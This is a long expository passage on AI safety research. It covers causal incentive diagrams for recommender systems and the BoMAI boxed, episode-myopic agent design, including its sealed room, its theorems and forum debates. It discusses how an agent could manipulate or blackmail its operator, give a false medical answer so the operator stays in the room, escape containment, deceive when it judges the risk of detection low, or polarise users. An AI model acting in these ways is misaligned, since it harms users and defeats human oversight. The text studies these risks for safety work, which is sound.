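
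### Drawing the right diagram

All these results assume that the diagram is correct, and a designer can easily leave out an important node. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, start from a standard description of a recommender, in which the state of the world is a record of recent clicks. In a naive diagram, each recommendation and the current record determine the next record, and the record determines the reward. No node represents what the user thinks, so applying the criterion would reveal no incentive to change it.

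To show what is missing, they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's hidden opinions, with an arrow to later clicks. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to later opinions, because people's interests change with what they read. Together, these arrows create the path from recommendations, through opinions, to later clicks.

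Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Recommendations could shift the simulated users' opinions in a way based on a known cause of opinion change on social media. The recommender consistently learned to polarise users early on, so that later recommendations would succeed more reliably. This is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can learn to polarise users when recommendations can shift their opinions, but it can't show how easily a real platform could shift real people's opinions.

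More data will not always reveal a missing arrow. Suppose every user were persuadable. The company's records would show 50 clicks for the heated feed and 30 for the neutral one. Those records would fit a diagram in which partisan opinions drive the extra clicks, but they would fit equally well a diagram in which people prefer heated posts and their opinions have no effect on clicks. Only the first diagram, which has an arrow from opinion to clicks, has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues give an abstract example of such a pair in *Agent Incentives*. To tell the two diagrams apart, the company would have to vary the feed and the opinion separately, for instance by counting clicks on the first few heated posts, before anyone's opinion has changed.

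Some arrows are easier to get right. Everitt and colleagues point out that many follow from the design, since the company knows what it has chosen to reward. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that can help with part of the drawing. It takes a causal graph and adds a value node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows to it from that variable and its direct effects. But the algorithm needs a suitable causal graph to begin with, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing opinions.

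Causal relationships that change over time are also hard to represent in a fixed diagram. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) lists the assumptions behind causal models of behavior and says the most substantial is that other agents' decisions do not affect an agent's utility function. A company would violate this assumption if it changed what it rewards after users complained.

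### The diagram the agent believes

Even a perfect diagram of the world may not describe how the agent makes its decisions. Ward and colleagues distinguish between using a SCIM to describe reality and using it to describe the agent's own view of reality. In one of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the objective model, hitting the pedestrian achieves Louis's goal. In Louis's own model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he has no reason to hit the pedestrian.

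The recommender can be wrong about whether changing users' opinions would increase its reward. If the original version has learned, falsely, that no user is persuadable, it expects 25 clicks from the heated feed and 30 from the neutral one, so it leaves opinions alone even though changing them would earn more clicks. If the redesigned version wrongly believes that its reward depends on real clicks, it expects a reward of 40 from the heated feed and chooses it, but receives only 25. It may learn from this, but by then the feed has already changed some users' opinions. Removing the arrow from the real system is therefore not enough unless the agent's world-model leaves it out too.

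Recent papers formalize this gap. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends influence diagrams to several agents that each have their own model of a shared reality. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that an incentive has no effect on behavior unless it enters the agent's decision problem. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies an agent that decides whether to deceive people based on how likely it thinks it is to get caught. In this model, the agent's long-run behavior is safe exactly when even the lowest risk it can believe in is high enough to deter deception, whatever the true risk is.

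*Epistemic Traps* recommends building agents that cannot form more optimistic beliefs. But if the true risk is low, this safeguard requires the agent to always be wrong about something useful to it. That is hard to reconcile with Richens and colleagues' finding that agents need accurate models to do well at long tasks.

A designer could instead try to find out which diagram the agent believes. Richens and Everitt's theorem allows this, again by finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. In Levine's example, an observer varies the probability of a hidden condition that determines which of two treatments works. At the probability where the agent switches treatments, it must expect both to work equally well, which gives an equation for its beliefs about their effects.

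The method requires the observer to know the agent's utility. Without that knowledge or some further assumption, many combinations of goal and world-model could explain the same behaviour. If the redesigned recommender shows the heated feed, it may be maximising predicted clicks with a mistaken model, or it may have acquired the goal of maximising real clicks. Even an observer who assumes that a SCIM correctly represents the agent's world-model may be unable to predict the agent's decisions exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what such an observer can infer.

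## A boxed agent that cares only about its current episode

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) combines a physical barrier with a short horizon. The barrier stops the agent from affecting the outside world during an episode, and the short horizon means it gains nothing from affecting the world after the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues present the room, an algorithm to run inside it, and theorems about how well the algorithm performs.

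### The room and the door

The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent and the operator exchange text and scores as in the earlier example of the assistant, with a limit on the length of each message. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is shut. The operator can press a button at any time to open the door, but this ends the episode before the door moves. The agent then gets a reward of 0 and a blank observation for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. Each episode also has a time limit.

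Cohen and colleagues include the operator to judge work that no program can score, such as a good argument or a promising research plan, and they stress that the operator is not a safety measure. Simpler tasks could do without an operator. Michael Cohen gave an example in the comments on his forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), which presented an early draft of the work. A machine could make whatever protein the agent specified, measure some property of it, and set the reward accordingly.

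Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and the next. A metal cage around the outside blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware, and the operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure with the operator inside. The designers consider the operator's job less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and think a nation or a large company could afford to build the system. They also checked whether an operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, and concluded that a human body stops about one every few years. The design assumes that there is no undiscovered way for information to travel.

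### Why outside events cannot raise the reward

In BoMAI's causal diagram, each action affects the state of the room, which determines the next observation and reward. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes, when the operator comes and goes. An action can therefore affect the outside world only once the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Those effects can change the rewards of later episodes, but the agent's utility doesn't include them. So no path leads from the agent's decision through the outside world to its utility, and by the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

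The outside world still affects the agent's reward, because an operator who arrives in a good mood may score generously. But the agent cannot change what happened before the episode began.

Both the room and the short horizon are necessary. Suppose each episode has ten questions, and the assistant averages 0.8 on each for honest work. Suppose also that after question 3 it can carry out a plan that is certain to succeed, in which it persuades the operator to do something in the outside world that gives the assistant control of its scores, so that every later score is 1. The operator could do this by email from an open office without ending the session, but would have to leave the sealed room to do it, which ends the session.

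| Design | Total from honest work | Total from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room, counts only this episode (BoMAI) | 8 | 2.4 |
| Open office, counts only this episode | 8 | 9.4 |
| Sealed room, counts this episode and the next 100 | 808 | 1,002.4 |

The plan costs BoMAI 5.6 points, but it pays under either of the other designs.

The argument applies even to an agent that knows there is an outside world, which Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to infer without ever observing it directly. But the agent has to learn its world-model, and the argument works only if that model agrees with the diagram. Cohen and colleagues therefore added a penalty on models that use a lot of memory during an episode, and proved a separate safety theorem that depends on this penalty.

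### How the agent chooses its actions

At the start of an episode, BoMAI finds the world-model with the highest posterior weight. It then computes the policy that maximises

E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ ],

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards of the episode's m steps and the expectation comes from that one model. The policy covers every reply the operator might type, so the agent can follow it until the episode ends.

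In some episodes BoMAI explores instead. A human mentor, who is not the operator, then chooses every action for the whole episode. The agent decides how often this happens by estimating how much it would learn. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy as well as its set of world-models, and gives a weight to each pair of one world-model and one mentor policy. Write w for a pair's weight now and w′ for its weight after a mentor-led episode. The expected information gain is

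IG = E[ Σ w′ log(w′/w) ],

where the sum runs over all the pairs and measures how far the weights have moved. The mentor takes over with probability min(1, η × IG), where η is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

In the earlier example, an assistant that is unsure how its operator scores answers gives a weight of 0.4 to the correctness model and 0.6 to the length model. Suppose each episode is a single question, and the assistant already knows the mentor would give the short, correct answer. If the operator then types 1, the weights move to 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum is 0.25 (using natural logarithms). If the operator types 0, they move to about 0.08 and 0.92, and the sum is 0.27. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.26, so with η = 1 the mentor takes over about 26% of the time. Once the assistant gives the correctness model a weight of 0.99, the mentor takes over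 only about 1.3% of the time.

### Why a human chooses the experiments

Most learning agents choose their own experiments. The simplest way is to try actions at random, but Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that this fails in general environments. Seeking the most informative experiments is more effective but also more dangerous. When Wei Dai asked on the forum why BoMAI needed a human explorer, Cohen replied that a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone to make sure it wasn't "a weird cheat code". He wrote that such an agent, left to itself, would try every computable policy until it died.

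BoMAI decides when to explore, but a human mentor chooses the exploratory actions. Exploration is then about as safe as letting the mentor do the task. Cohen can guarantee that the agent eventually does at least as well as whatever policy does the exploring, which here means at least as well as the mentor. The drawback is that the agent gathers evidence only about actions that it or the mentor takes. If neither tries to tamper with the computer, the agent's beliefs about tampering go untested.

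### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems about performance require the agent's prior to give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. They also require the prior's entropy, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, to be finite.

The Limited Exploration Theorem concerns how often the agent calls on the mentor. If pᵢ is the probability that the mentor leads episode i, then

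E[ p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + … ] < ∞.

The proof treats information as a limited supply. The agent expects to learn at least pᵢ × IG from episode i, because the mentor leads it with probability pᵢ. Since pᵢ is at most η × IG, this amount is at least pᵢ²/η. The agent can't expect to learn more in total than its initial uncertainty, so the squares must have a finite sum. That reasoning uses the agent's own expectations. To get a result about the real world, Cohen and colleagues divide by the prior weight on the truth, which gives an upper limit of

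η × (entropy of the prior) / (prior weight of the true environment × prior weight of the mentor's policy).

The theorem allows the probability to fall as 1/i, for example, because the squares of these probabilities add up to about 1.64. The mentor would then lead about 14 of the first million episodes on average, although the requests would never stop entirely. But if the entropy is 100, η is 1 and each of the two prior weights is one in a million, the limit on this sum is 10¹⁴, so the theorem would permit the mentor to lead all of the first hundred trillion episodes.

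The Human-Level Intelligence Theorem compares the rewards that the agent and the mentor can expect to earn in an episode. With probability 1, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin in only finitely many episodes. In symbols, with V for the true expected reward in episode i,

lim inf (V of BoMAI − V of the mentor) ≥ 0 as i → ∞.

The proof first shows that the agent's chosen model becomes accurate about the agent's own plans and about mentor-led episodes. It becomes accurate about the plans because the agent keeps carrying them out and seeing the results. It becomes accurate about mentor-led episodes because the exploration probability goes to zero, which means the agent must expect to learn almost nothing more from the mentor. That can happen only if its predictions about the mentor are nearly right.

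The agent picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so that value is never below the one predicted for the mentor's policy. If both predictions are within 0.1 of the true values, the plan can be worse than the mentor's policy by at most 0.2. This margin shrinks to zero as the predictions improve.

"Human-level" here means earning as much reward as this mentor would earn from this operator, so a poor mentor sets a low standard. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would far exceed human level, because they doubt that any person learns everything that can be learned from their own observations. They suggest that if the operator supplied enough relevant data, the agent could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor knew little about the subject. Once users were satisfied with the agent, they could dismiss the mentor, but they would lose the guarantee of further improvement.

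### An algorithm that nobody can run

To be sure that its hypotheses include the true environment, BoMAI needs a vast set of them, such as every environment that a computer could simulate. It would have to simulate the entire world alongside a great many alternatives. Planning is also impractically slow, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With two possible actions at each step, a 100-step episode has about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Cohen and colleagues call the algorithm "wildly intractable".

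They defend it by arguing that nobody can prove anything about "future AI" without first specifying a definite algorithm. They draw a comparison with minimax, the rule in game-playing programs of choosing the move with the best worst-case outcome. Minimax is far too slow to play perfect chess, but they argue that nobody could have conceived of DeepMind's AlphaZero without it. They hope the features that make BoMAI unambitious will likewise carry over to practical systems.

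A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* objected that this hope fails if the agent is impossibly slow by the time it becomes safe. Cohen agreed with the principle, but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on its slowness. He expected a practical version to sample possible plans instead of checking them all, and said that researchers would have to find out whether each shortcut preserved the safety result. The argument for the room and the short horizon depends less on the idealised algorithm than the theorems do, because it applies to any agent that maximises only its current episode's reward and correctly believes that the door works as designed.

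### What the agent still gains from the operator

The operator is inside the room, so the barrier does not stop the agent's text from influencing the operator's beliefs and, through them, the reward. Wei Dai asked whether the finished agent would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and Cohen said yes. Wei Dai thought "benign", the draft's term for the agent, was too strong. The published paper claims only that the agent is "unambitious".

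The mildest consequence is that BoMAI tries to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Paul Christiano saw this as the main obstacle to using the system, since people would get "answers that look good to a human" instead of good answers. He thought anyone who relied on it in a world full of less restricted AI advisers would quickly fall behind. Cohen accepted that the operator must be able to turn success at the task into a reward without leaving the room. BoMAI can therefore work on giving a plausible answer to a hard question, but not the true one.

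The rule that protects the outside world also gives the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Suppose this is the third of ten questions and the right answer is yes. If the agent says yes, the operator leaves, the episode ends, and the agent's total is at most 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. If it says no, it can expect at least 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 from the other nine questions, even if the operator gives that answer a zero. Wei Dai suggested having the operator enter one total reward for the episode, so that a longer stay would earn the agent nothing extra. He called this only a partial fix. For instance, an operator who rushed to hospital might not stop to enter a score, so the agent could still lose reward by telling the truth.

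Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Since it doesn't care about the outside world, it has no incentive to disable the threat. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. They also doubt that threatening an existential catastrophe would be the most credible way to get a high reward. Their first point is sound, provided the operator remembers it under pressure and does nothing, but doing nothing also means throwing away any useful work from the session.

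Another commenter argued that the system is safe because the operator is easy to manipulate. A capable agent will take the easiest route to a perfect score, so it will never solve a problem that is harder than manipulating the operator. If designers make the operator harder to manipulate, the easiest route may become breaking out of the room. Cohen agreed that this limits the agent's usefulness, though he expected manipulation to be quite hard compared with other tasks. But he thought the system is safe because the agent has nothing to gain outside the room, which is true only if the room is secure. The commenter did not trust any room to hold a superintelligence. If the room can fail, making the operator harder to manipulate could let the agent solve harder problems but also make the whole system more dangerous.

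### Unintended effects outside the room

Even an agent with no outside goals can change the outside world by accident. Wei Dai worried less about the agent hypnotizing its operator than about it giving the operator a new worldview. The agent might talk the operator into beliefs that implied being generous to the AI, or give a series of answers that felt deeply insightful. The operator might then want to share those ideas. Wei Dai feared that extremely persuasive bad ideas could spread and permanently limit what humanity achieves, even though nothing in the agent's objective rewarded their spread. Ward and colleagues would call this a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car in their garage fire example.

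Cohen accepted that nobody could rule this out. He compared it to the first nuclear reaction, which produced unprecedented temperatures and gave people good reason to ask whether the atmosphere would ignite. A superhuman conversationalist might similarly produce unprecedented states of mind. But he thought extreme outcomes rarely happen unless something is pushing towards them. Most people with an unusual devotion can't take over the world, and BoMAI has no reason to teach its operator how. He also suggested looking at history for evidence, and did not think even Christianity had been virulent enough, or harmful enough to humanity's values, to count as an example.

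The agent might cause some harm without involving the operator. A commenter called cousin_it asked how the agent would know not to run internal simulations containing a great deal of suffering. Cohen answered that it wouldn't, and that somebody would have to add that feature.

### Whether trial and error would be enough

Cohen and colleagues reply to most of these worries that a deceived operator is not a catastrophe. If BoMAI has no ambitions outside the room, its developers can adjust the setup until it works, as they do with current AI systems. If a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can learn from the failure, ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode ask for the best argument that the new one will fail, which should make them better judges with each round.

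Wei Dai pointed out that the best-sounding criticism may be just as misleading as the proposal. That criticism then needs its own criticism, and so on, so the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially. In debate, the scheme that inspired this procedure, two AIs search through the arguments and a human judges the result. But a losing debater can claim that its opponent is manipulating the judge. Cohen suggested that the judge should stop reading the accused debater and give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. A commenter replied that a debater who really was manipulating the judge would then still win 75% of the time after being caught.

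Wei Dai also argued that repeatedly repairing the agent is itself dangerous. Suppose there are 100 ways to manipulate an operator, one of them catastrophic, and the agent is equally likely to find any of the ones its developers haven't blocked. If they abandon the design after the first incident, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. If they block each method after it appears and continue through 30 incidents, the chance is 30%. Cohen wasn't persuaded, because he thought catastrophic manipulation was very unlikely when nothing in the agent's objective favours it, and the two never resolved the disagreement.

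In 2019 there was little evidence about how well an AI could persuade people. There is now much more, most of it from conversations with AI systems far less capable than BoMAI would be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched 6,923 people with AI systems or human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

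The most worrying result for trial and error is that people were bad at noticing when a persuader told them something false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, just as they did with accurate ones. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims. An operator who scored answers by how convincing they were could easily end up rewarding the number of claims, and the developers might not know there was anything to fix.

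Training did little to help people compete with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The training was for the people doing the persuading, so the result shows how hard it is to match the AI but doesn't measure how hard it is to resist. Only weak evidence suggests that better-informed listeners are harder to win over. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

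Changing the conditions of the conversation worked much better, which supports Cohen's side. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Wei Dai had suggested similar limits in 2019, on the number of exchanges in an episode and the length of each answer. Both are easy to build into BoMAI's room. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and participants found it less useful, with their ratings of how much they had learned from it falling by almost 12 points out of 100.

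Persuasion can also change what people do, and BoMAI needs its operator to type a high number. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by less than 7p. An operator gives up even less by typing a generous score than by giving away a pound.

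The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. Cohen thought it plausible that BoMAI would make its operator devoted to it. The fading suggests that such devotion might not last after one conversation, but this does not protect the reward, because BoMAI receives it before the door opens. An operator might also return for hundreds of episodes, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

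None of this shows whether an idea from inside the room could do lasting damage to humanity. The AI systems in these experiments shifted opinions on ordinary policy questions, and an agent that had studied one operator over many episodes might do much more. The experiments do suggest that trial and error needs some check other than the operator's own impression. Sometimes the operator can get that check outside the room. For example, a cancer researcher can test the proposal in a laboratory and return knowing whether it worked.

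Cohen once considered building such a check into the reward. The operator would read BoMAI's answer and then make a prediction on a randomly chosen question, such as whether a certain compound will suppress a certain protein. Someone would later score the prediction against the facts, and that score would be the agent's reward. In the agent's models, its answer could not influence those facts, so it would have no reason to interfere with them. Persuading the operator would then increase the reward only if it led to a better prediction. But Cohen thought that under the most obvious scoring rule, the agent would tell the operator to predict that nothing works, because most things don't. He left the idea out of the paper to keep the design simple, and said he had little confidence that it would work.

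## Making the learned world-model show no gain from outside action

BoMAI gains nothing from acting outside its sealed room, but it has to learn this. Cohen and colleagues found one mistaken world-model that predicts such a gain and that ordinary experience would never correct, so they designed the agent's prior to give that model less weight.

### What the operator types and what the computer stores

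During an episode, the operator types a score for each answer and the computer stores it. After the episode, somebody could change the stored score, but nothing can change what the operator typed. The agent can therefore form two models of its reward. In the operator model, the reward for an answer is the score the operator typed. In the memory model, it is the score the computer's memory holds at some later time. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* gave the example of a year later.

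The memory model is dangerous because it can predict a gain from outside action. Suppose the assistant averages 0.8 per question over ten questions. After question 3, it can persuade the operator to leave the room and start a process that changes all ten stored scores to 1. Leaving ends the episode, so the operator model predicts a reward of 0 for the other seven questions.

| World-model | Predicted total from honest work | Predicted total from the plan |
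|---|---|---|
| Operator model | 8 | 2.4 |
| Memory model | 8 | 10 |

If these were the only two models, BoMAI would carry out the plan whenever the memory model had a weight above 0.5, because it plans with the most probable model. An agent that averaged over both models would do so only if that weight were above about 0.74. In both cases the operator would be outside the room acting on the agent's instructions, even if the extra reward never arrived.

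Observing more scores does not help the agent tell the two models apart. If nobody alters the memory, the stored score always equals the typed one, so both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes, and the ratio of their weights never changes. Their predictions differ only for actions the agent does not take. Cohen said on the forum that he took months to notice the memory model.

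Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, and point out that all results in computer science assume this. The assumption matters more than usual here because BoMAI calculates its weights from the history in its memory. If somebody altered the scores, the altered scores would count as evidence for the memory model.

### Letting the agent find out by trying

The agent could discover that the memory model is wrong by acting on it, and a commenter on the forum argued that this made any special treatment of memory unnecessary. If the agent tries the plan and the high scores don't appear, the memory model loses weight. Suppose the memory model gave the high scores a 99% chance, while the operator model was almost certain of zeros. One failure would make the memory model about 100 times less likely relative to the operator model. The agent could therefore make only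 a limited number of attempts before abandoning the memory model for good, and BoMAI's safety theorem concerns only what happens eventually.

Cohen understood the point, but he wanted a proof that did not rely on dangerous behavior along the way. The commenter replied that the theorem proves less than that, because it concerns only the limit, and that many things similar to memory could cause the same problem. Cohen answered that in his proof the agent's predictions about untried actions become harmless without ever being tested. The commenter was right about what the theorem states, but the special prior still has a purpose because it can stop the agent from ever trying the plan.

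### Little memory during an episode, unlimited memory between episodes

The evidence can't favor the operator model, so the prior has to. Cohen and colleagues chose a prior that depends on how much memory each model needs during an episode.

They represent every world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads or writes one symbol at a time on tapes divided into cells. Each machine has five tapes.

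| Tape | Contents | When the machine can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Action tape | The agent's actions, in order | It reads one action at each step of an episode |
| Noise tape | Random bits | At any time |
| Output tape | Predicted observations and rewards | Only during an episode |
| Short work tape | Working memory of ℓ cells | At any time |
| Long work tape | Working memory without limit | Only between episodes |

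Because of the random bits, the same actions can produce different outputs on different runs. The model's probability for a given score is the share of runs that produce it. The full set of machines includes the true environment as long as some program with access to random bits could simulate the world. Cohen and colleagues consider the existence of such a program a very weak assumption.

The operator model fits this arrangement well. During an episode, it has to keep track of the room, including the operator's state of mind, and a room can be in only finitely many states. When the episode ends, the machine can use the long tape to work out what happens outside, then copy anything relevant, such as the operator's mood the next morning, to the short tape before the next episode. In this model, the outside world does not change while the door is shut, so an agent that plans with the model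 expects no gain from influencing the outside world.

The memory model cannot postpone the same work. It has to output the reward for question 3 during the episode, because the output tape stops when the episode ends. To predict whether the operator will later alter the stored score, the machine has to simulate the operator's life outside the room using only the short tape, so it needs a larger ℓ.

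Each model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ times a separate factor that depends on the machine's rules. The designer chooses β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, each extra cell halves a model's weight. If the memory model needs ten more cells than the operator model and the other factors are equal, it starts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely and stays that way for as long as the two models predict the same scores.

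The other factors may differ. Suppose the memory model's factor is 5,000 times larger than the operator model's. With β = 0.5, the memory model still leads by about 5 to 1. With β = 0.4, the penalty for ten cells is a factor of about 9,500, so the operator model leads by about 2 to 1.

A severe penalty also slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 100 more cells than a crude one, and each episode's evidence favors the accurate model by a factor of 2. The accurate model catches up after 100 episodes if β = 0.5, and after 333 if β = 0.1. It eventually catches up for any β above zero, because the penalty is fixed and the evidence accumulates. But a detailed model of a real room with a person inside would need far more than 100 extra cells.

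### What makes a model benign

Roughly, a model is benign if its rewards for the current episode do not depend on anything the agent's actions cause outside the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that this definition makes no literal sense, because a model's reward is a number that a program calculates, so events in the outside world can't cause it. They therefore ask which real quantity the model's rewards match.

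A feature here is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world and has a value after each action. A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have exactly the same probabilities as the feature's values would have in reality. Maximising reward within the model is then the same as maximising that feature in the real world. The model is benign if it models some feature that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions.

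| What the model's rewards match | Benign? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score the operator types | Yes | The operator types it before the door opens |
| The score that memory holds after the operator has left | No | The operator could change it from outside |
| The typed score, except that any answer containing a digit gets 0 | Yes | The prediction is wrong, but it depends only on the room |
| Nothing in the real world | No | There is no feature to meet the condition |

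A benign model can therefore be false and can even lead to harm. For example, a model could predict typed scores correctly, except that it predicts a 1 whenever the operator has firmly decided to alter the stored scores later. That decision is a state of the operator's brain, which is inside the room, so the model is benign. An agent that planned with it would still try to talk the operator into the decision, and the damage outside the room would be a side effect. The model needs an extra rule, which may give it a smaller prior weight than the plain operator model. But the memory penalty would hardly lower that weight further, because the operator model already has to track what the operator is thinking.

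The proof also needs a measure of accuracy. A model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if, given the history so far and the agent's policy, its probability for any future event differs from the true probability by at most ε. This requirement is strict because an event can depend on the whole future. Suppose that the operator gives a 1 with probability 0.80 and otherwise a 0, and that a model puts this probability at 0.81. The model is off by only 0.01 on each question. But over 100,000 questions, it assigns a probability near 1 to the average score exceeding 0.805, when the true probability is near 0. An ε-accurate model therefore can't keep making even small errors of this kind. But it can be completely wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

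### The assumption behind the safety theorem

Let μ be the true environment, and let Space(ν) be the number of cells ℓ that a model ν has available during an episode. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε and with probability 1, every world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy but not benign uses more space than μ. The intuition is that any accurate model has to simulate the room, and a model that isn't benign also has to simulate outside events before the episode ends.

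This assumption ties danger to memory use, so what remains is to show that the penalty removes models that use too much memory. Lemma 1 does this. Write ν̂ᵢ for the most probable model at the start of episode i. The lemma states that, whatever policy the agent follows,

P[ from some episode on, Space(ν̂ᵢ) ≤ Space(μ) ] → 1 as β → 0.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the models that use more space than μ into one weighted average. By a theorem Hutter published in 2009, there is at most a 1/c chance that this average keeps returning to points where it gives the evidence at least c times the probability that the truth does. They then make β small enough that μ's prior weight is more than c times the combined prior weight of those models. If c is 1,000, there is at least a 99.9% chance that, after some point, no model using more space than μ ranks first.

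The required β can be extremely small. Suppose the factors for the different machines add up to 1, and the true environment's machine has a factor of one in a million. If μ uses L cells, its prior weight is proportional to 10⁻⁶ × β^L. The models that use more cells have a combined weight proportional to

β^(L+1) + β^(L+2) + … = β^(L+1) / (1 − β).

The ratio between them is 10⁻⁶ × (1 − β)/β, so a lead of 1,000 requires a β of about 10⁻⁹. Each extra cell would then make a model a billion times less likely. In practice, designers would not know the true environment's factor, so they could not calculate how small β has to be.

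### Eventual Benignity

The safety result itself is the Eventual Benignity Theorem:

P[ from some episode on, ν̂ᵢ is always benign ] → 1 as β → 0.

The proof is by contradiction and combines three facts about the most probable model:

- From some episode on, it is ε-accurate on-policy. Hutter's work on sequence prediction shows that this happens with probability 1, provided the prior gives some weight to the truth.
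- Whenever it is ε-accurate and not benign, it uses more space than μ. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
- From some episode on, it never uses more space than μ. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as β shrinks.

Suppose all three hold, but in infinitely many episodes the most probable model is not benign. In a late enough one of those episodes, the model is accurate and uses no more space than μ. But since the model is accurate and not benign, the assumption implies that it uses more space than μ, which is a contradiction. So the most probable model must be benign in every episode after some point.

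The mathematics is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the assumption. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans. Human mentors could teach it this through repetition.

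That is a plausible defence against an agent that has not noticed what the door does, but a weaker one against the memory model. When the door opens early, the computer stores a row of zeros, and the memory model also predicts zeros unless somebody later alters the stored values. The mentor's demonstrations therefore fit both models equally well.

As another precaution, Cohen suggested on the forum that the mentor choose every action for a long initial period. He was discussing an earlier version of the proof, but the same idea works for the published one. If the period lasts until models that use too much space have dropped out, a model that isn't benign can lead afterwards only while it is still predicting badly. Cohen compared the agent at that stage to a self-driving car, which is dangerous only if it is confused. He couldn't think of a plausible model that would be both leading and dangerous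 at that point, but he put little weight on this because he had taken so long to notice the memory model.

### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used posted results for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They measured the size of the environment by the number of variables that describe its state, and memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of variables is then a poor measure of the environment's size.

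| Task | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tended to go with wider networks, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9. But both measures are poor. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of state variables, yet the network for the harder one is four times as wide, so width partly reflects difficulty. Tasks with 6, 8 and 11 variables all use a width of 64, which suggests that programmers chose a convenient number out of habit rather than looking for the smallest network that would work. Width also describes only the widest layer, not the whole network.

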